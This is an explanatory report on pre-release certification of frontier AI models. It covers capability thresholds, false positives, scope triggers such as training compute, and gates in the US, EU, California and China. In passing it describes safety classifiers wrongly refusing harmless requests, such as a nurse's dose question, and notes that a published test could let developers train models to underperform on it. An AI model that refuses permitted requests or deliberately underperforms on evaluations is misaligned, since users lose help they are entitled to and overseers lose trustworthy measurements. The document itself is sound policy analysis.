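# Certifying AI Models Before Release: Capability Thresholds and False Positives

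## What pre-release certification is and what counts as a false positive

Pre-release certification makes whether and how an AI model is released depend on an assessment of its dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Each regime has a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at or above which the developer must hold the model back, restrict who can use it or add safeguards before release. A law can require certification, or a developer can adopt it voluntarily, so the certifier, meaning whoever makes the release decision, may be a government agency, an outside evaluator or the developer itself.

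A threshold low enough to catch the dangerous models will also catch some harmless ones. A harmless model that the certifier treats as dangerous is a false positive. How much a false positive matters depends on where in the process it happens and who bears the consequences.

### Frontier models and the ways to release them

Certification proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are a subset of foundation models. Developers train foundation models on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks; the well-known chatbots run on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. *Frontier AI Regulation*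 (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) bases its definition on risk, including highly capable foundation models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety.

A threshold for certification could be based on general ability or on danger, and both have problems. Anyone can check a benchmark score, but a ranking by general ability includes capable models that pose no threat. It also misses specialised models that are dangerous in one area and poor at everything else, as Brundage and colleagues concede. A threshold based on danger fits the purpose better, but someone has to assess a model's danger before knowing whether the rule applies to it. Anderljung and colleagues list this circularity among their own uncertainties.

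"Release" is a looser word than it sounds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts as deployment the release of a standalone model, an application or a service, and notes that developers can do it gradually, behind a gate or through hosted access. For certification, four forms matter:

- internal use, where the developer's own staff work with the model;
- access for selected partners;
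- public access through a chatbot or a programming interface, with the model still on the developer's servers;
- open weights, where the developer publishes the numbers that make up the model and anyone can run or modify it.

The forms of release differ most in how easily the developer can undo a mistake. A developer can quickly restrict or withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall published weights. In February 2023, for example, Meta shared the weights of its language model LLaMa only with researchers who applied. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites.

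A model can cause harm before its public launch. Staff and paid testers often use it well before the public does, and thieves can steal it. A certificate required only for public launch comes too late to prevent that harm.

### What certification adds to reporting, audits and liability

Three other tools partly overlap with certification. One is a reporting duty, which requires a developer to tell the authorities something, often after the event, but doesn't by itself stop a launch. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay, according to *AI*, a November 2026 explainer from the Lebanese news site Libnanews.

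An audit of company practice examines the organisation rather than a particular model, so an auditor could find the company's practices sound without deciding whether its next model should be released. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine information security, internal deployment and how a company makes safety decisions, because testing a model in isolation misses risks that come from the rest of the company. Six US technology companies have accepted a version of this. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement that appears in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet.

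Liability applies last, after someone has been harmed. That person sues, and a court makes the company pay. The prospect of paying may make companies careful beforehand (sometimes too careful), but no official has to predict anything. Certification can prevent harms that no payment would repair, but it relies on a certifier's forecast of what a model will do in other people's hands, and that forecast can overestimate or underestimate the danger.

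### Four outcomes of a test

Any test that either flags or passes each item has four possible outcomes. Suppose a certifier tests a hypothetical set of 100 models, of which 10 are actually dangerous.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 (correct) | 2 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Harmless | 27 (false positives) | 63 (correct) | 90 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless models that the test flags, here 27 of 90, or 30%. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous models that it passes, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The base rate is the share of all tested models that are dangerous, here 10 of 100, or 10%.

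People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flagged models that are harmless. In this count, 27 of the 35 models the certifier flags are harmless, or 77%. A regulator would be wrong to conclude from "30% false positives" that seven in ten flags are correct. The gap comes from the base rate, which is the share of all tested models that are dangerous. If 50 of 100 models were dangerous, the same test would flag 40 dangerous models and 15 harmless ones, so only about a quarter of its flags would be mistaken.

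In practice, nobody can fill in the left-hand column with such confidence, because "dangerous" isn't a fixed property of a model. Hazard is the harm a model could do, while risk is how likely and how severe that harm is, given who uses the model and with what protections. A model that can write working attack code presents the same hazard on a locked research server as on a public website, but the risk is very different.

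Anderljung and colleagues add that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to it significantly increases the risk of harm compared with what people could already do without the model. This increase is usually called uplift. A model that repeats what library books say about a poison may produce alarming text but almost no uplift, so flagging it for that text would be a false positive by this standard. They also want assessors to allow for society's defences. If those improve, a flag that was once correct can become a false positive even though the model hasn't changed.

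### Three levels at which harmless things get caught

The first kind of false positive is a harmless model that has to be tested. A regime needs a scope trigger, a measurable feature such as training compute or revenue that determines which models or developers must be assessed. These triggers are only a crude guide to risk. Brundage and colleagues use "false positives" for this case, meaning audits that are unduly burdensome given the real risk of the system or company.

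Certification takes the developer's money and staff time, and it delays release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's client note on the voluntary federal framework of June 2026, suggests that developers consider whether their release schedules should allow for a government access period of up to 30 days. A large company can absorb a month's delay. Brundage and colleagues worry more about small startups, which might drop a product because they lack the capacity for even a light audit.

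False positives also take up certifiers' time. By one estimate, only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier models from outside the companies that build them. When one of them spends a week on a harmless model, they have less time to examine dangerous ones, so enough false positives at this level can lead to false negatives later.

The second level is a harmless model withheld from everyone or from all but a few partners. The developer loses revenue, but much of the harm falls on people who never get to use the model. For open weights, that includes academics. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour restricting some frontier models, still credit open release with making capable AI cheaper and enabling research that helps the public hold developers to account. The people who would have benefited have no obvious say in the certifier's decision, and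 many will never learn what they missed.

The third level comes after release, when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. Developers commonly supplement the main model with a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that flags requests or answers as dangerous and blocks or reroutes them. It may flag a nurse's question about a fatal dose, even if she is asking so that she can avoid one. She then loses a few minutes or abandons the task, and the developer may lose her as a customer. A single refusal does little harm, but a classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of ten million harmless requests blocks 100,000.

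The false positive rate has a different denominator at each level: all harmless models in the market, the harmless models under test, or the harmless requests that users send. A claim that a regime has "few false positives" therefore means little until one knows which level it refers to. For example, a certifier could release every harmless model on time, and those models could still refuse thousands of harmless requests a day.

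### Why dual-use capability makes the problem hard

A dual-use capability serves both harmless and harmful ends, so the harmless ability and the dangerous one can be the same. In the cases discussed so far they were different, and a good enough test could tell them apart.

Suppose a hospital's appointment software crashes whenever someone uploads a file with a very long name. A security engineer at the hospital asks a model whether the crash would let an outsider run their own code on the server, and requests a test file that would settle it. She has to decide tonight whether to take the system offline. A criminal who has noticed the same crash sends the model the same request, word for word.

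If an engineer and a criminal send the same request, blocking it is a false positive for the engineer, and answering it is a false negative for the criminal. A classifier that sees only the text gives both requests the same score, so no cutoff (the score at which it treats a request as dangerous) can separate them, and neither can a better text classifier. Information from outside the text would help, such as who is asking, whether they have permission to test the server, and whether the software's maker has already issued a fix.

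The same problem arises in judging whether a model that excels at finding software flaws is dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues allow that automated flaw-finding could help defence more than attack, provided defenders find and patch flaws more effectively than attackers find and exploit them. Whether holding the model back was a mistake then depends on how effective defenders and attackers outside the laboratory are. A capability test measures only the hazard, so the certifier has to judge how the two groups compare.

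### The licensing proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing AI models reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He suggested that the government consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. He said lawmakers could regulate by computing power, but he preferred a capability threshold. He was reluctant to say which capabilities concerned him when Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him. Senators of both parties still liked the general idea, and the law firm Pillsbury listed Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a new federal agency. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, a newsletter article from the same week, argued that the proposal wasn't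 ready.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, written by a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, followed in July. It described three increasingly strict compliance tools: voluntary certification, penalties imposed by an authority after a breach, and a licence required before wide deployment and possibly before development. It modelled the deployment licence on the licensing of drugs. Its precedent for a development licence was experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate in the United States even for testing.

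The paper also proposed four grades of assessed risk. A model with no severe risk would face no extra restrictions, and one with uncertain results would be carefully monitored, for perhaps 12 months. A model with some severe risks and some safe uses would be released with safeguards, such as an assistant that can help create vaccines but, without significant safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would evade those vaccines. Only the last grade, severe risk that nobody can reduce with enough confidence, would keep a model off the market. Under this scheme, a false positive may be as mild as placing a harmless model one grade too high.

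Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing, the strongest tool they proposed, was justified only for the highest-risk activities. They warned that applying it to the models of 2023 could create burdens out of proportion to the risk, and they admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulator to use. Both they and Altman, in his testimony, proposed a threshold without specifying where it should be, although its position determines how many harmless models a regime catches.

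Positions have since changed more than once. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that ill-considered rules must not slow down American AI (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were again asking for stricter rules. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that they cited their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. That same month, the Lebanese press published a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for an international authority similar to a drug regulator. Companies would have to show it a model's expected benefits and possible harms before marketing the model.

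### The order of a certifier's decisions

Anyone running a pre-release certification regime must first define the gate, meaning who decides, on what evidence and by what date. They must then set the scope trigger, which determines which models need testing. Next, they must define what counts as a dangerous capability, find a way to measure it, and choose the cutoff, the score at which a model counts as over the threshold. They must also decide which safeguards would make it acceptable to release a model above the cutoff. Finally, they need ways to correct mistakes, such as exemptions, tiers of access and appeals.

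The harm each choice does depends on the others. A loose trigger does little harm if the test that follows is quick and accurate. A low cutoff does less harm if a developer whose model exceeds it can add a classifier and still release the model, though many of the false positives will then be harmless user requests that the classifier blocks.

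## Choosing the gate: who decides, on what evidence and by when

Of China, the United States and the European Union, only China legally requires an official decision before a public launch, as of December 2026. The US government invites developers to submit their models. The EU and California require assessments and documents, but not official approval of the release. American lawmakers and one AI company have proposed stricter gates, which differ most in what happens when an official is slow, unsure or wrong.

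The National Security Agency (NSA), which appears in the first two rows of the table, is the US agency for signals intelligence and code-breaking.

| Gate and its status | Who decides | What the test covers | What crossing the threshold triggers | Time limit, and what follows | Is the threshold public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US, in force) | NSA director | Cyber capabilities | A designation, and an invitation to give early access | Up to 30 days of access; nothing defined afterwards | No |
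| American AI Security Act (US, in committee) | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological threats | Developer must generally follow NSA recommendations | 30 days plus a possible 30; then developer may release | Depends on the Commerce rules |
| Anthropic's draft bill (US, company proposal) | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Bioweapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Judge may halt the release | 72 hours for the evaluator's report; no fixed review before launch | Yes, as a level of harm |
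| Hazard-level framework (US, policy paper) | Agencies set levels; federal examiners check safeguards | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | Stricter safeguards at each level | None | Yes, within six months |
| Filing regime (China, in force) | Cyberspace Administration of China | Content of answers; refusals | No public launch without a filing | No fixed limit; developer waits | Yes |
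| AI Act (EU, in force) | Developer, with the AI Office supervising | Systemic risks | Developer must reduce the risk | No waiting period | Partly; developers set their own risk levels |
| SB 53 (California, in force) | Developer | Catastrophic risks | Developer follows its own published policy | No waiting period | Only as far as the developer publishes it |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 addresses one danger, a model's ability to break into computer systems. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

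The rest is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Because the 30 days come before the partner release, a company that wants its partners to have the model for a month before the public launch might have to give the government access two months ahead.

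On paper, a model that crosses the order's threshold is labeled and its developer receives an invitation. The order bars officials from reading this section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, and it gives them no instructions for handling a model that turns out to be dangerous.

The White House completed the framework by its August deadline, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported the next day that American companies' open-weight models were exempt. If that is right, the framework leaves out the form of release that a developer can't undo. The omission may matter little while American open models trail the best hosted ones, but it would matter more if they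 caught up.

Accounts of which models the framework covers are hard to reconcile. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that only top-tier American products would face review. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The government still hadn't released the framework by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed several unknowns, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether a developer that takes part may also share its model with foreign governments.

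### Why critics call it licensing

A licence is normally a permission that a developer needs to release a model lawfully, and the order creates no such requirement. Critics who call the arrangement a licence are describing how they expect it to work in practice.

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects to the designation. He said that a developer chooses only whether to hand over access, while the NSA decides whether the model is "covered", using a benchmark that the developer can neither see nor contest (Breaking Defense, 2026). He is right about models the NSA can already reach, such as anything on public sale, but less clearly so about unreleased ones, because the NSA would struggle to benchmark a system that the developer keeps on its own servers and declines to share.

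A broader argument is that a company can't safely say no. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) thinks the process ran on government pressure for its first eight weeks, and that laboratories probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. In that period, Anthropic's frontier models went offline for 19 days under an export-control order, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a two-week gated rollout. About 100 organisations had early access, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) likewise describes a "voluntary" framework backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

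The Commerce Department issued the export-control order under separate legal powers, so the order isn't evidence that Executive Order 14409 itself compels anyone. But the government has shown that it has another way to stop a model and is willing to use it, and a company deciding whether to volunteer would be foolish to ignore that. De Mooy's inference about the laboratories' motives is plausible, though companies may also cooperate for their own reasons, such as wanting to tell customers that a model has been through the government's review. If large customers came to expect that, companies would find the review hard to skip even without a threat.

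Supporters and opponents of licensing now describe the current system in similar terms. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), who support strong federal rules, remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

### A developer who thinks the designation is wrong

Consider a company whose model finds and repairs flaws in its customers' software. The model scores highly on the NSA benchmark because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. The company believes the designation is a false positive. It argues that the model gives attackers little uplift because free tools already find most of these flaws.

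The developer couldn't have predicted this result during training, since the threshold is classified. It can ask the government for a determination, but the order has officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so the developer may never learn the model's score. It also doesn't know whether the test measured the model's raw ability or the advantage over existing tools, which is the point it wants to dispute. The order provides for no written reasons and no appeal, and a general clause states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

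The NSA's director would also both set the standard and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside expert in a position to catch an error. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and existing contracts with the Defense Department, and they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The paper considers the added time and expense manageable.

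Our hypothetical company can still decline to take part and release its model. It would do so without knowing how much the government minds.

Large companies are somewhat better placed. Semafor reports that the White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers largely missed the preview, and that a coalition of left and right wants the text published. A company that has read the rules can adjust a model before anyone tests it, while others may not learn what the threshold is until their model has crossed it.

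There is a case for some secrecy. Semafor's columnist argues that the government has little to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the practical purpose is to give officials an early look at what is coming. What they learn could help with both cyberattack and defence, so a government would want to keep it private. Publishing a test would also let developers train their models to do badly on it.

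De Mooy answers that the government can publish a threshold and keep the test classified. Export-control rules did this for decades, with public limits such as the length of an encryption key. The comparison is limited because a company can check the key length of its own product but can't interpret a score on a benchmark it hasn't seen. The government could still publish a list of abilities that trigger review, such as carrying out an attack without human help, and a simple screen that developers can use to find out in advance whether to expect a review, both of which De Mooy suggests.

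Secrecy also prevents outsiders from counting mistakes. Days after Trump signed the order, his administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models for national-security risks, to stop publishing its assessments. De Mooy wants annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, for how long and with what result. Those figures would show whether the gate flags almost everything or almost nothing. To find the false positive rate, someone would also have to check afterwards which flagged models were harmless.

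### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control the companies promised: monitoring of their models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord has no penalties, and companies don't have to publish the audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

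Besides the auditor and the minimum standards, the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to form the internal team and announce a process for the controls by 31 December, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). No audit result obliges a company to delay a model, though an auditor's findings might well persuade it to.

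### A clock that runs in the developer's favour

The American AI Security Act would make government review compulsory and limit it. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, the Commerce Department would write the rules for "covered foundation models". Developers would give the NSA access to such a model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would look for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

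The NSA would have 30 days to finish its review, extendable by 30. The developer would then generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government didn't finish the review in time. Executive Order 14409 has no such rule, and De Mooy had complained that nobody could tell from the GPT-5.6 rollout when the review period started, what justified an extension or what happened when it ended.

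Releasing models by default when a review is late keeps an overloaded agency from holding up harmless models, but it also lets dangerous ones through. Suppose developers submit three models a month and the NSA can finish two reviews. Under the bill's default, about one model in three would eventually reach the market without a finished review. If developers had to wait for a decision instead, the queue would grow by one model every month, and most of the models in it might be harmless. Under either rule, the agency could reduce the problem by reviewing the most dangerous-looking models first, if a quick screening can identify them.

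The default does not help a developer whose review finishes on time but reaches the wrong answer. That developer must still follow the recommendations. The bill also requires another review each time a developer deploys a model after a substantial modification. Four such updates a year, each with a full extension, would mean up to 240 days under review. The number of reviews therefore depends on how the Commerce Department defines "substantial".

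Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That is a reason to involve the NSA, but the NSA would also need enough capacity to meet its own deadlines.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

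### A judge between the government and the release

The AI developer Anthropic has drafted a bill under which the government would need a court's agreement to stop a release. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports the terms, citing Politico. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, would periodically assess a laboratory and its models. The laboratory could pay the evaluator as long as this didn't compromise the evaluator's independence.

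The government could block a model only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, an AI-enabled cyberattack or a laboratory losing control of its model. An evaluator who saw a chance that such an event was imminent would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release. No other federal agency could order a halt.

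A model is stopped only if the evaluator, the department and the judge all act against it. This means fewer harmless models are stopped by mistake, but more dangerous ones are released, because one wrong judgement is enough to let a model through. Suppose, for illustration, that each would wrongly act against 20% of harmless models and correctly act against 90% of dangerous ones, and that their judgements were independent. All three would then act against 0.8% of harmless models (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) and about 73% of dangerous ones (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so more than a quarter of the dangerous models would be released. In reality the three would share much of the same evidence, so their mistakes would overlap and both effects would be smaller.

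The threshold is public, but it defines severity much more clearly than likelihood. Almost any capable model poses some risk of injuring more than 50 people. A judge would have to decide whether a chance of one in ten is enough to meet the threshold, or one in ten thousand, and two judges could reasonably disagree.

Anthropic has an interest in the design of the bill, which is still a lobbying draft. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline by directive in June, and under the draft it would have to persuade a judge. A company spokesperson told Politico that the bill reflects a framework Anthropic has promoted to federal and state lawmakers since June.

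### Published hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper of November 2026, proposes that the government first define in writing what counts as dangerous. This approach is modeled on the US Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities, each with its own required safeguards, and on the biosafety levels that health authorities assign to laboratories. The proposals are not in the form of a bill.

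The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set the capability thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would test the thresholds against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for putting them into effect.

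Federal examiners would then work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and systems, as bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors already do in their industries. Examiners would review safeguards while a model was still in development, so a developer might hear of a problem months before launch instead of at the end of a 30-day review. The developer would also have more chances to show that an examiner had misunderstood the model. But a well-known weakness of bank supervision is that examiners who spend years inside one company can come to see things its way.

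A graded scale makes some false positives less harmful. If an examiner places a harmless model one level too high, the model would need extra safeguards, but its developer could still release it, much as in the four-grade scheme that Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2023. The comparison with biosafety is limited, because a laboratory's biosafety level depends mostly on which organism it handles, and scientists can identify the organism. Examiners have no equivalent way to classify an AI model, so two of them might test the same model and assign it to different levels.

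The paper sets no review deadline and leaves unclear whether an examiner could stop a launch or only report that the safeguards fall short, which are the points that matter most to a developer with a finished model.

### The other American bills, and their prospects

Hashim and colleagues compare three more bills that were competing by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws.

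- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model, which makes it a licensing regime in the strict sense.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal as well as external use. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months to come into effect.
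- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and has no binding federal safety standards.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act let the Commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the secretary found an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under this rule, the government would intervene much later than if it had to approve every release. The rule would catch few harmless models, but it would leave most dangerous ones unrestricted until the danger is close.

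A separate bipartisan group of Senate negotiators discussed a power to block models, with companies able to challenge those decisions in federal court, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework under which independent auditors would verify safeguards before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

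Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need a good number of Republican votes. Trump suggested in September that existing powers were enough. A compulsory federal gate therefore needs either his agreement or a much broader coalition than any of these bills has attracted so far.

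### China's two-sided refusal test

China has had a compulsory gate since August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This includes popular chatbots. The requirement doesn't cover internal use or research if the company offers no service to the public. The measures set no maximum time for the review, and developers must wait while their filings are pending.

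TC260-003, a technical document that China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, sets out the details of the test. Under it, the developer builds two banks of at least 500 questions each. One contains questions the model should refuse, on subjects such as inciting subversion of the state, promoting terrorism or ethnic discrimination. The other contains questions the model should answer, including ones on China's political system, history, customs and ethnic groups, and on subjects such as gender and health. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded the document in November 2025 and still tests both refusals and answers.

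The assessor draws at least 300 questions at random from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones, which allows up to 15 errors of each kind with samples of 300.

A developer therefore can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question, because such a model would score 100% on the forbidden bank but fail the permitted one badly. Many permitted questions concern the same subjects as the forbidden ones, so a filter that blocked any mention of ethnicity, for instance, would also block a question about a minority's traditional festivals. None of the American gates in the table has a published limit on how often a model may refuse harmless requests.

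A sample of 300 gives a fairly reliable result unless the model's true refusal rate is near the limit. A model that refuses 3% of permitted questions would fail about 2% of the time, and one that refuses 8% would pass about 3% of the time. A model right at 5% has a close to even chance of passing, and a developer could improve its chances by testing several slightly different versions.

The developer assembles the question banks, so it can also choose permitted questions that are easy for its model. For a service with millions of users, 5% is a substantial allowance, but the share of harmless requests refused in daily use should be much lower because ordinary traffic contains a much smaller share of sensitive questions than the test bank.

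The gate also guards against a different danger than the American gates do. Its forbidden questions are mostly about political and discriminatory content, so a model could pass without anyone learning whether it can find software flaws or help design a pathogen. The state also decides which questions count as harmless. The standard scores a refusal to discuss a banned political subject as correct, though many people outside China would call it a false positive.

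A regulator could borrow the two-sided design without the political content. For cyber capabilities, it would write one set of requests from attackers and another from defenders, then set a limit for each. Some requests would belong in both sets, like the one both the hospital engineer and the criminal sent. The test would at least measure how often a safeguard fails people like the engineer.

### European and state duties before release

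The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess general-purpose models with systemic risk before release, but not to get approval. The Act identifies these models mainly by training compute. Developers must evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, reduce the risks they find, and protect the models from theft. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also send a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office around the time of launch, but they don't have to wait for a reply. The Commission can later demand information, run its own evaluation, impose fines, or order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. This process delays the launch of a harmless model little, though the developer still pays for the assessment. However, a dangerous model may already be in use when the Commission acts, and if its weights are open, an order to withdraw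 it would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety policy and, by the time they deploy a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state afterwards. A developer sets its own thresholds and can release a model without any official reading the report. In September 2026 the state added the first state-level rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Such rules can make audits more trustworthy, but they don't by themselves require an audit before release. Illinois lawmakers have also passed a frontier safety bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's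 *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

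## Deciding which models must be tested

Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, holds more than two million of them, and certifiers can test only a tiny fraction. Every certification scheme therefore needs an easily checked criterion for deciding which models must be tested. Regulators and researchers have used or proposed four kinds: the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's benchmark scores, and an official's decision about a particular model.

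If a trigger misses a dangerous model, nobody tests it, so no later step can correct the mistake. Including a harmless model is easier to fix, because a good test can still clear it after some expense and delay. This is an argument for a broad trigger, as long as the duties it sets off are light.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, one chip would need about 1,000 years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

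A common way to estimate a model's total training compute is to multiply its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, cites the same figure from Austria's regulator.

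The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and required developers of models above it to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genomes and proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

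The American threshold is ten times the European one, a gap equal to about 20 months of growth when Heim and Koessler wrote, because training runs were growing about fourfold a year. In July 2024 they counted several models above the European threshold and none officially reported above the American one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed the European threshold of 10²⁵ and 81 will have passed the American threshold of 10²⁶. Each threshold will cover more models every year unless it is raised.

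There is also disagreement about which computation to count. The EU includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in one of the most extreme cases they knew. That was a fair simplification in 2024. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers have since come to rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and on giving the finished model more computing time for each answer.

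No trigger counts the computing a model uses when it runs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the EU's rule, the revoked American one and the UK's emerging code, and finds that none of them covers it. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or tries many answers. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but a developer who can replace some training with more computing at run time can end up below a threshold based on training alone.

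### The dispute over compute as a measure of risk

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute is a poor guide to danger and that no government has justified the threshold it chose. Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, points to small models that outperform far bigger ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

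This example is less damaging than it looks, because compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters, and Meta trained its smaller model on far more text. By the shortcut above, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations and Falcon about 4 × 10²⁴, so Llama used about a fifth of the compute, though it is 22 times smaller. Still, a fivefold difference is enough for a newer model to fall below a compute threshold that an older, weaker model exceeds.

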